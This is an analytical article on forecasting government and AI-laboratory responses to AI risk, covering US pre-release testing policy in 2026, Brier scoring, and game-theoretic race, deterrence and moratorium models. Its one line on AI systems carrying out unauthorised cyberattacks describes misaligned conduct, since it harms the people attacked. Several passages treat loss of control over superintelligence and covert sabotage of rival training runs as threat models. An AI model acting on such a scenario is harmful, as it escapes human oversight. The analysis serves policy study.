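# Forecasting how governments and AI laboratories will respond to AI risk when their internal decisions are hidden

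## What is being forecast and why the evidence is thin

Forecasting how governments and AI laboratories will respond to AI risk means estimating how likely they are to make a particular choice, such as passing a safety law or holding back a dangerous model. An AI laboratory here is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Forecasters borrow from political science, intelligence analysis and the psychology of judgement. Their main difficulty is that officials and executives make most decisions in private. They therefore have to make assumptions about who decides and what those people want, and two careful forecasters who make different assumptions can reach very different probabilities.

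One open question at the start of December 2026 was whether, within a year, the United States would require developers to submit their most capable models for government testing before release. On 2 June that year, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme, in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill to make such access mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models and, in general, act on its recommendations before deployment.

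A forecaster who treats the United States as one decision-maker might suppose it has two aims, staying ahead of China and avoiding a disaster. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes unauthorised cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out. These attacks raise the expected harm from releasing a model that nobody outside the company has checked, while a 30-day review would shorten the lead over China only slightly. The forecaster would then expect the decision-maker to move towards making review compulsory, and might put the probability at 40%.

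A forecaster who looks at the separate people involved starts by counting votes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. But the president could veto a bill, and WPXI notes that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so the Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Supporters of regulation are also divided. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Others disagree over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, a dispute that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes. This forecaster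 might put the probability at 10%.

Both figures are illustrations, and the first is less stable. Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* that when Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order in May, he said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A forecaster who gives that aim more weight would get 5% instead of 40% from the one-actor reasoning.

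The first forecaster used a unitary-actor model, which treats a state or firm as one decision-maker with one consistent set of aims. Anyone using such a model works out which option serves those aims best, given what the actor knows and how its rivals are likely to respond. The second used a disaggregated model, meaning any model in which an outcome results from several organisations, officials or factions inside the state or firm. Here the forecaster has to find out who has a say, what each of them wants, and which rules and routines they must work through. (Graham Allison's 1969 study of the Cuban missile crisis, the usual starting point, set one model of the first kind beside two of the second.)

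### Statement, decision, implementation, reversal

A forecast may concern a statement, a formal decision, the implementation of that decision, or its reversal. News reports often fail to distinguish between these. Gottheimer announced his testing bill on 18 September, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that he had introduced it that day. MeriTalk dates the formal introduction to 10 November. A forecast that he would introduce the bill by the end of September would therefore be judged right or wrong depending on which outlet was used to check it.

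Statements take little effort, and one person can make or withdraw them. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, announced that major companies would share unreleased models for evaluation. By 21 May the announcement was no longer on the department's website (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

A formal decision needs a signature or a majority. Agencies with deadlines and limited staff then implement it. After the June order, they had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported it final on 4 August. If a decision is later reversed, a successor with other aims often does it. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results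 with the government, and officials put the requirement into effect the following January, according to Boak (2024) in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

Because different people control each step, a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the next. In spring 2026 the US government was worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws. A forecaster could have inferred that the government would want early access to similar models, and correctly predicted an order. The same reasoning would not have predicted the cancelled ceremony and would have helped little with the order's terms. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026)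 found that the maximum access period fell from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the signed text. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* adds that officials had at first meant the scheme to be compulsory. Knowing how the Treasury and the NSA meet deadlines would have helped a forecaster predict the August framework, but hardly at all with predicting the president's signature.

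The steps also multiply. The probability that compulsory testing is in force on a given date is

P(decision) × P(implementation in time, given the decision) × P(no reversal by then, given implementation).

With illustrative values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 the product is 0.135, less than half the figure for the decision alone.

### Explaining a decision and predicting one

Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* sets out several explanations for the cancelled signing. Politico reported that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called the president that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also called. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Trump himself gave China as the reason.

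Each account fits the cancellation because everyone offering one already knew the outcome. Anyone predicting it on 20 May would have needed to know that Sacks, whom officials counted as a supporter, had begun to raise objections that night, and the call surprised even the White House staff. The China explanation has the further weakness that concern for the American lead accounts equally well for the cancellation on 21 May and the signing twelve days later, once the access period was shorter. Before the event, it gave no reason to expect one date over the other.

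Retrodiction means applying a model to an event whose outcome is already known. It can expose a model that fails to fit even the past, but it makes other models look more accurate than they are, because the analyst can choose the participants and their aims after seeing the result.

Better access would reduce this problem but not remove it. In *The Limits of Prediction*, an essay in the CIA's journal, Bobby W. (2019) recalls a senior analyst who said that even a seat in a foreign cabinet meeting would not tell him what the country would do, because too many people and interests were involved. In Bobby W.'s account, intelligence analysts do well when they extend a present trend over a short period and badly when they have to predict whether or when it will break. The essay is a practitioner's summary of other people's research and contains no scored forecasts of its own. Still, the May episode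 fits this account closely, because outsiders could tell the direction of policy but not the date.

### What outsiders can see

| Where | Mostly public | Mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Bills, votes, executive orders, budgets, speeches | White House meetings, classified assessments, private lobbying |
| Beijing | Laws, draft rules, leaders' published speeches, Party newspapers | Debate among top leaders, disputes between ministries, intelligence reporting |
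| Brussels | Commission proposals, parliamentary amendments and votes, final laws | Closed negotiations between the institutions, bargaining by national governments, private lobbying |
| AI laboratory | Released models, published safety policies, executives' statements | Training plans, most internal test results, board discussions, unreleased models |

Public documents can be quite informative about implementation. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in the 2027 budget, which MeriTalk reports is about $77 million more than the previous year. Such a figure can help a forecaster judge whether an agency will have the people to carry out a new duty, but it is much less useful for predicting whether anyone will create that duty.

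In Washington, leaks fill part of the gap. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* relied on two people who had seen a draft order for an industry self-regulator. Six technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump at a public ceremony in September, but Zuckerberg's role emerged only through press reports. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarised those reports, which said he had pitched the idea at a state dinner and then written the draft. People choose which quarrels to leak about for their own reasons, so leaks are far from a random sample of internal disputes.

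Leaks don't reveal everything that matters either. Trump's June order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability and setting the threshold above which the framework covers a model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Outsiders may never learn how close a given model came to that threshold.

The available evidence differs in Brussels and Beijing. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents. Its passage left a long record of drafts and votes, but the final bargaining took place in private. Chinese officials rarely criticize one another to reporters, so outsiders rely on authoritative texts, publications that may signal policy because the leadership controls their wording. Analysts have developed methods for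 interpreting such evidence, but the methods vary in reliability.

Laboratories are in some ways harder to observe than governments, because a private company has no general duty to publish its deliberations. Anthropic has disclosed that it moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out a security incident as the cause, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Outsiders know about the delay and the reasons for it because the company chose to describe them, and they cannot independently check the reasons. Anthropic was less open about its lobbying, confirming that it had given lawmakers a draft safety bill but declining to say how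 widely it had pitched the bill, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

New laws are giving outsiders slightly more information about AI developers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the state's testing programme can study only what companies disclose, and that the Act does not provide information about unreleased models. In October, DiMolfetta's (2026) *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* reported a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that firms disclose how they use AI to build new models.

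### Closed archives and few cases

Historians eventually see much of what governments keep secret, but only after a long wait. The United States automatically declassifies most secret records after 25 years, with exemptions for sensitive material, and EU institutions open their archives after 30. Chinese law sets 25 years, with wide exceptions. Governments defend the delay as protection for living sources and for officials who give frank advice. A classified American memorandum from 2026 would reach the 25-year mark in 2051, far too late to correct today's forecasts of AI policy, and laboratories may never open their files.

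With so little inside information, forecasters naturally fall back on a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, but AI policy offers few such cases. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes two earlier attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, both of which failed. Two failures are very weak evidence of how likely such attempts are to succeed. Even if each had a 78% chance of success, both would fail about one time in twenty.

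A forecaster can get more cases by widening the class, but the added cases will be less comparable. By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The proposals for compulsory federal safeguards had not become law by late November (Tam, *United States*). But many of the bills were only months old and several overlapped, so they are not dozens of independent trials. Only a few percent of all bills in Congress pass. State laws suggest a higher rate, since Tam lists new duties on developers in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. The starting figure for compulsory federal testing could be 2% or several times that, depending on which of these classes seems comparable.

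### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if its question is worded so that people who otherwise disagree will agree on the answer. "Will the US make AI testing compulsory?" is too vague. Anthropic's draft bill would require companies to test their own models and admit independent evaluators, which some would call compulsory testing and others would not. People could also disagree about whether Biden's order counts, since it required companies to share test results. A better question is "Between 1 December 2026 and 30 November 2027, will a legal duty take effect that obliges a developer to give a US government body access to a model before its first public release?" This wording also distinguishes deciding to impose a duty from putting it into effect. Congress could pass Gottheimer's bill in the autumn of 2027 and the answer could still be no, because the bill leaves the detailed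 rules to the Commerce Department.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened. Each event counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table applies the formula to three invented forecasts about real events.

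| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Trump sign an order on testing advanced models by 31 May 2026? | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Will agencies finish the voluntary framework by 31 August 2026? | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Will Congress make pre-release testing compulsory by 30 November 2026? | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.74, and dividing by three gives 0.247, barely better than always saying 50%. The first question, which the forecaster missed by two days, accounts for 0.64 of that total. Had its deadline been 30 June, the same 80% forecast would have added only 0.04, and the average would have been 0.047. With only three questions, the wording of one can turn a mediocre record into an excellent one, which is why forecasting tournaments score people over many questions.

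The two forecasters from the start of December have the same problem. If compulsory testing does not arrive within the year, the 40% forecast scores 0.16 and the 10% forecast 0.01. If it does arrive, they score 0.36 and 0.81. We could not tell from either result which way of modelling the government is better, since an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. A fair comparison needs a series of such questions and a benchmark, normally the score from forecasting the base rate each time.

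Scored forecasts are also skewed towards visible events. A question about a signature or a vote can be resolved clearly, but questions about whether a model came close to the classified threshold, or whether a laboratory delayed training for the reasons it gave, may never be resolved, in which case they are not scored.

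## The state as a single rational actor

Besides a single decision-maker with consistent aims, a unitary-actor model needs two more premises. The state knows its options and can estimate what each would lead to, and it takes the option with the best expected result, weighting the value of each possible consequence by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(k | a) × u(k)

Here a is an option, k is a possible consequence, p(k | a) is the probability of that consequence if the state takes option a, and u(k) is how much the state values it. The forecaster estimates these probabilities and values, then predicts that the state will take the option with the highest expected value.

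In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Suppose the American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of such a system if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The government considers these outcomes equally bad, so each has a value of −1 and anything else has a value of 0. Building then has an expected value of −0.1 and holding back −0.2, so the forecast is that the United States will build. If the government put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, the forecast would be that it holds back, even with the same aims.

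Most work of this kind adds a rival who reasons in the same way, so each side's best option depends on what the other does. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. A game can have several equilibria, in which case the model narrows the forecast to those outcomes but doesn't determine which one will occur.

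### Racing

Many later models of an AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published in a journal in 2016. It models n development teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The teams could belong to companies or states, and each is a single decision-maker. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The "enmity" e runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

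Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

with s capped at 1. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. Knowledge of each other's capabilities makes matters worse for the two hostile teams, raising the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

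*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that can respond to one another over time, and information has a different effect in this model. A firm's newest capabilities stay hidden from its rival until it deploys them. The longer the delay before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build by breaking an agreement to slow down, and the stronger its incentive to do so. Seeing a rival's work earlier therefore supports restraint, whereas it undermined safety in the one-off race. A forecaster predicting the effect of better monitoring has to decide which of the two situations the real one resembles.

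*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) argues that fast AI progress makes states' strategies easier to predict, because access to AI capabilities would outweigh everything else that normally shapes international politics. According to the paper, once AI does most of the work of AI research, the state with the best systems will also improve them fastest, and its lead can only grow until nobody can resist it. The paper predicts that unless states coordinate to prevent it, the superpowers will enter a race with heavy state backing. The race would end with one state dominant, humanity losing control of the AI, or a major war started by a state that was falling behind. The paper also argues that the future becomes harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate research.

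This is also an argument for treating each state as one actor. If a single consideration outweighs all others, officials who disagree about everything else should still choose the same policy. But the officials themselves have to believe that it outweighs the others, and believe it early enough to affect what they do. A finance minister who doubts that AI will ever automate research has no reason to give up other aims for a race.

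### Sabotage and restraint

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that states rely on their own strength for security because no authority stands above them. A rival's attempt to build superintelligence then threatens a state because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The threatened state therefore has reason to disrupt the project, by covertly degrading the rival's training runs or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres. The leading state can foresee this, so it does not make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

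Amadori and co-authors also think a lagging state may attack, but they expect a destructive war to follow. The outcome depends largely on whether the leading state believes the threat and gives way in time. Assuming both states are rational does not settle this, because a rational leading state may still think the other is bluffing.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the MAIM forecast into three premises and estimates the probability of each, conditional on the ones before it.

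| Premise | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates research | Even superintelligence may struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
| China will then attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust American promises that nobody could enforce | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
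| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | The American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Development could continue in hardened or scattered data centres |

The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. This result is sensitive to modest changes in the inputs. Raising each probability by 15 percentage points would give 48%, and lowering each by 15 points would give 11%. Delaney gives MAIM a chance of about one in four, while Hendrycks and colleagues, who make the same assumption about who decides, describe it as the existing state of affairs.

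Katzke and Futerman predict restraint from the same premises that advocates of racing use. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first, a view of state behaviour known as defensive realism. They argue that a race under these conditions would be very dangerous for everyone in it, because it could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or concentrate so much power at home that democracy would not survive. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint to being the only one to develop superintelligence.

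In the paper's illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both develop superintelligence. If only one develops it, that state gets 2 and the other gets 0. The game is a trust dilemma because it has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both develop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by developing regardless of what the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to develop. If q is the probability that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10q and developing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. This is the basis for the paper's view that an agreement could survive with imperfect verification. But the conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, each state would have to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold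 back.

### A moratorium that serves both states

Katzke and Futerman assume that the danger is large enough to make restraint attractive. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the danger has to be. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and the choice depends on five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
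|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far one state leads in computing power, research and wealth | 0 (level) upwards |
| W | Winner's advantage: how much the loser of a safe race gives up | 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) |
| C | Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1 | Can exceed 1 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty: uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence | Above 0 |
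| s | Safety level: the probability that the winner keeps control of its system | 1 for a pause, 0.85 for a race |

If both states make the same choice, the leader's probability of getting there first is

P_win = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where exp is the exponential function, and its probability of losing is P_lose = 1 − P_win. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ. A state's expected utility is then

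EU = P(it wins) × [s_own − (1 − s_own) × C] + P(it loses) × [s_rival × (1 − W) − (1 − s_rival) × C].

The second bracket includes the harm C because a catastrophe caused by the winner also ruins the loser. A pausing state can still win in this model, so "pause" here means slower development with full precautions. A permanent ban would need a different model.

By comparing the expected utility of pausing with that of racing, the authors obtain two thresholds. For the leading state, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

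C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × P_lose − 1,

and it is the best reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ [s × W / (1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × P_lose − 1.

The lagging state has the same thresholds with P_win in place of P_lose.

With s = 0.85, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two evenly matched states each have a 50% chance of winning if both do the same, and B is 1.5. A state that races alone raises its chance to 82%, which is the incentive a moratorium has to overcome. The first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59, so a mutual pause is stable only if a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. The second threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86.

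| Cost of catastrophe, C | Authors' name for the range | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Preemption | Both race |
| 1.59 to 8.86 | Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 8.86 | Safe Harmony | Both pause |

The paper's fourth possible outcome, Subversion, cannot occur between equals because it requires a leader far enough ahead to pause safely and a laggard that still sees a chance to overtake. If the capability gap is 0.2 and the other values stay the same, the formulas place Subversion between costs of 1.35 and 3.56. In that range the laggard races, but the leader pauses because it still has a 62% chance of winning. At higher costs both pause.

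Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has been rising, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, and the government safety institutes founded since. These are evidence of greater concern, but they are not measured on the scale of C, so they cannot show whether governments are near 1.59. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published both the 2023 letter and a later call to prohibit superintelligence.

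### What office-holders count

The paper concedes that real governments contain "countless nested games". A party in power in Washington, for example, is also trying to win the next presidential election, and what helps it win may harm the country in the long run. The paper leaves this problem to future work, but a small change to its example shows how much the problem can matter.

Suppose the true harm to the country from a catastrophe is 4. The people in office count only 30% of it, perhaps because they expect most of it to come after they have left, so they act as if the harm were 1.2. The table gives the expected utility of each combination of choices for the two evenly matched states.

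| Own choice | Rival's choice | Utility at C = 4 | Utility at C = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Race | Pause | 0.204 | 0.548 |
| Pause | Race | −0.308 | 0.035 |
| Race | Race | −0.175 | 0.245 |

At a cost of 4, a state does better by pausing if it is at least about 31% confident that its rival will pause. At 1.2, it does better by racing whatever the rival does. The forecast changes from "a pause is possible" to "both will race", although the national interest has not changed. This happens even if only one of the two governments discounts the cost in this way. The other, still acting on the full cost of 4, is below the 8.86 threshold, so its best reply to a racing opponent is to race as well.

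With these numbers, the forecast flips if office-holders count less than about 40% of the national cost but all of the benefit of winning. C is measured relative to the value of a safe win, so if officials counted only 30% of both, the ratio would still be 4 and the forecast would not change. The objection therefore works only where officials get credit for a technological lead sooner, or more reliably, than they get blame for a disaster. Officials who expected to take the blame personally could count more than the full cost, and at about 2.2 times the national cost they would pause even against a racing rival.

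National and personal interests could also diverge over who controls superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman warn that control by a few people would harm the state, but those people might see it as a benefit.

The unitary-actor model can still work if the forecaster uses 1.2 instead of 4. It would still treat the state as one decision-maker with consistent aims, but those aims would differ from the nation's. However, the forecaster had to look inside the government to find the new number.

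### When a divided government acts as one

The strongest defence of the unitary-actor model accepts that governments are divided. In a paper on the subject the political scientist Christopher Achen asked when a state with bureaucratic politics is representable as a unitary rational actor. The core of the argument is simple. Suppose that internal bargaining always produces the option x with the highest weighted sum of the members' utilities:

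U(x) = w₁ × u₁(x) + w₂ × u₂(x) + … + wₙ × uₙ(x)

Each u is one member's utility, and each w is a fixed weight that reflects that member's influence. The sum gives every option a single number, so the government can rank its options consistently. If it prefers a treaty to a race and a race to sabotage, it must also prefer the treaty to sabotage. When the members agree about probabilities, the government can also rank uncertain options consistently, because a weighted sum of expected utilities equals the expected value of the weighted sum. An outside observer could not distinguish this government from a single person with the utility function U.

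A forecaster who could work out U from a government's past choices would not need to know about its factions. Graham Allison's observation that governments consist of organisations and bargaining officials would still be true, but it would not improve the forecast. In *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, Brehm and Gates (2015) favour studying the individuals within public agencies. But they grant that treating an agency as a whole can explain its cumulative performance well, although it hides the agency's internal conflicts.

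The argument fails if the weights change. A government might have a security adviser who thinks racing is 6 points better than pausing and a science adviser who thinks it is 4 points worse. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = +1, and the government races. Suppose a serious accident then makes the president listen more to the science adviser, and the weights become 0.3 and 0.7. The sum is now 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, and the government pauses, although neither adviser has changed their mind. Someone who treated the government as one person would conclude that its aims had changed, and could not have predicted the change. If David Sacks's call to Trump did stop the signing in May 2026, influence can shift within a morning.

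Fixed weights are most plausible when the same people handle a series of similar decisions under the same leader, and least plausible around elections, resignations and emergencies. In the extreme case, the leader can overrule everyone else and has a weight of 1, while the others have a weight of 0.

A government can also decide by a rule that does not add up utilities. Suppose three agencies each rank three policies towards a rival's superintelligence project, and the choice between any two policies is made by majority vote.

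| Agency | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Race | Pause | Sabotage |
| Foreign affairs | Pause | Sabotage | Race |
| Defence | Sabotage | Race | Pause |

Commerce and Defence prefer racing to pausing. Commerce and Foreign Affairs prefer pausing to sabotage. Foreign Affairs and Defence prefer sabotage to racing. Each agency's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No utility function can represent them, because racing would have to score above pausing, pausing above sabotage, and sabotage above racing.

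The outcome then depends on the order in which the agencies consider the options. If they first compare racing with pausing, racing wins and then loses to sabotage, but if they start with pausing and sabotage, pausing wins and then loses to racing. The policy they consider last wins, so the official who sets the agenda can choose the result. An outsider would need to know the order to forecast the result, and it is usually harder to discover than the agencies' views.

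Few governments hold formal votes among agencies, but a similar cycle can arise wherever any two agencies can override the third. The cycle disappears if they bargain according to how much each cares. Suppose Commerce gives racing a value of 10, pausing 9 and sabotage 0, Foreign affairs gives them 0, 10 and 3, and Defence gives them 6, 0 and 10. The rankings are the same as before, but with equal weights the totals are 16 for racing, 19 for pausing and 13 for sabotage. The government would pause, and the unitary-actor model would describe it correctly. The model's accuracy can therefore depend on how a government settles its disagreements as well as on how deep they are.

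### Inferred aims, guessed payoffs and differing beliefs

Even a government that acts as a single actor can be hard to forecast, because outsiders cannot observe its aims directly. A forecaster who infers those aims from the government's behaviour can make almost any behaviour look rational. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Someone whose model predicted a Chinese race could reconcile it with the facts by assuming that China's leaders fear losing control of the technology, expect the winner's advantage to be small, or have not yet understood what is at stake.

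Roussel and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on safety testing as a sign that governments were taking the risk of losing control more seriously. By that reasoning, President Trump's repeal of the order was a sign that they were taking it less seriously. If C goes up whenever a government regulates and down whenever it deregulates, it only describes the policy it was supposed to predict.

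Forecasters can answer this objection by estimating a state's aims from one set of decisions, writing them down, and using them to forecast a different set before the outcomes are known. A failed forecast would then count against the model. It also helps to limit the aims in advance, as defensive realism does by putting survival first. If a well-informed state knowingly let a rival become dominant to save money, that would count against defensive realism. Because a defender of the theory could reply that the state was not well informed, the forecaster should also record beforehand what the government believes.

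The payoffs are a separate weakness, because a forecaster who knows what a state wants may still have to guess how much it wants it. Roussel and colleagues put the risk from racing at 15%, a judgement based on surveys. In one of these surveys, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, depending on the wording of the question. The values of W and σ are based on even less evidence. The next table applies the formulas to evenly matched states for the three combinations that the paper maps.

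| Assumptions | Mutual pause stable from | Pause best even against a racer from | Forecast at C = 1.2 | Forecast at C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Both race | Either |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 | Either | Both pause |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 | Either | Either |

A change of 0.1 in σ shifts the forecast from uncertain to a firm prediction of a pause, and nobody knows how to measure σ. Governments face the same uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles and that existing tests are imprecise, so two states may disagree about which is ahead.

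Because the payoffs are guesses, the model mostly supports conclusions about the direction of an effect. In all three rows a higher perceived cost makes a pause easier to sustain, and for evenly matched states a smaller winner's advantage does the same. A forecaster can use this to judge whether an agreement becomes more or less likely after a frightening accident, but needs another source for the starting probability. Trying several sets of payoffs also shows which assumption deserves more research. Here, at a cost of 4, the forecast depends more on σ than on W.

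The last objection is that officials in the same government may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or about whether superintelligence is possible at all. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, the superpowers have not clearly stated what winning an AI race would mean, largely because of continuing disagreement within each. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who expects the lack of a shared understanding of the stakes to undermine coherent national strategies and deterrence. MAIM would be especially vulnerable, since it relies on the threatened state recognising the danger and on the leading state expecting the threatened state to act.

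Averaging the officials' beliefs does not always solve the problem. Suppose two equally influential officials both value the benefits of racing at 1. The first thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and rates its harm at 2, so her expected harm is 0.1. The second thinks there is a 25% chance and rates the harm at 10, so his expected harm is 2.5. The average expected harm is 1.3, more than the benefit of 1, so a government that adds up its members' expected utilities would not race. A forecaster who models the government as one official with the average belief, 15%, and the average harm rating, 6, gets an expected harm of 0.9, less than 1, and predicts a race. The forecast is wrong because the official who thinks a catastrophe is more likely also thinks it would be worse. If the two officials agreed about the harm, the averages would give the right answer.

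Such disagreements matter less when one person makes the decision, or when officials all work from the same intelligence assessment. An attack would probably also bring officials' beliefs closer together. Delaney uses a similar idea to justify treating the United States and China as unified actors. He calls this "somewhat accurate" for China but has reservations about the United States, where many independent private companies make key decisions about AI development. He thinks the simplification is still reasonable in some cases, because the American government would probably take a more active role in managing the geopolitical risks if China began to attack AI projects.

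That reasoning fits his third premise, about how the United States would respond to an attack, better than the period before one. Whether there is an American bid for superintelligence to attack depends on choices companies are making while the government's role is still limited. Delaney also stops treating each country as a single actor in some of his arguments about the premises. He notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, that Chinese institutions might find it hard to start attacks even if strategic logic favoured them, and that hawks in Washington might prevail over officials who wanted to negotiate.

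## The state as organisations and bargaining officials

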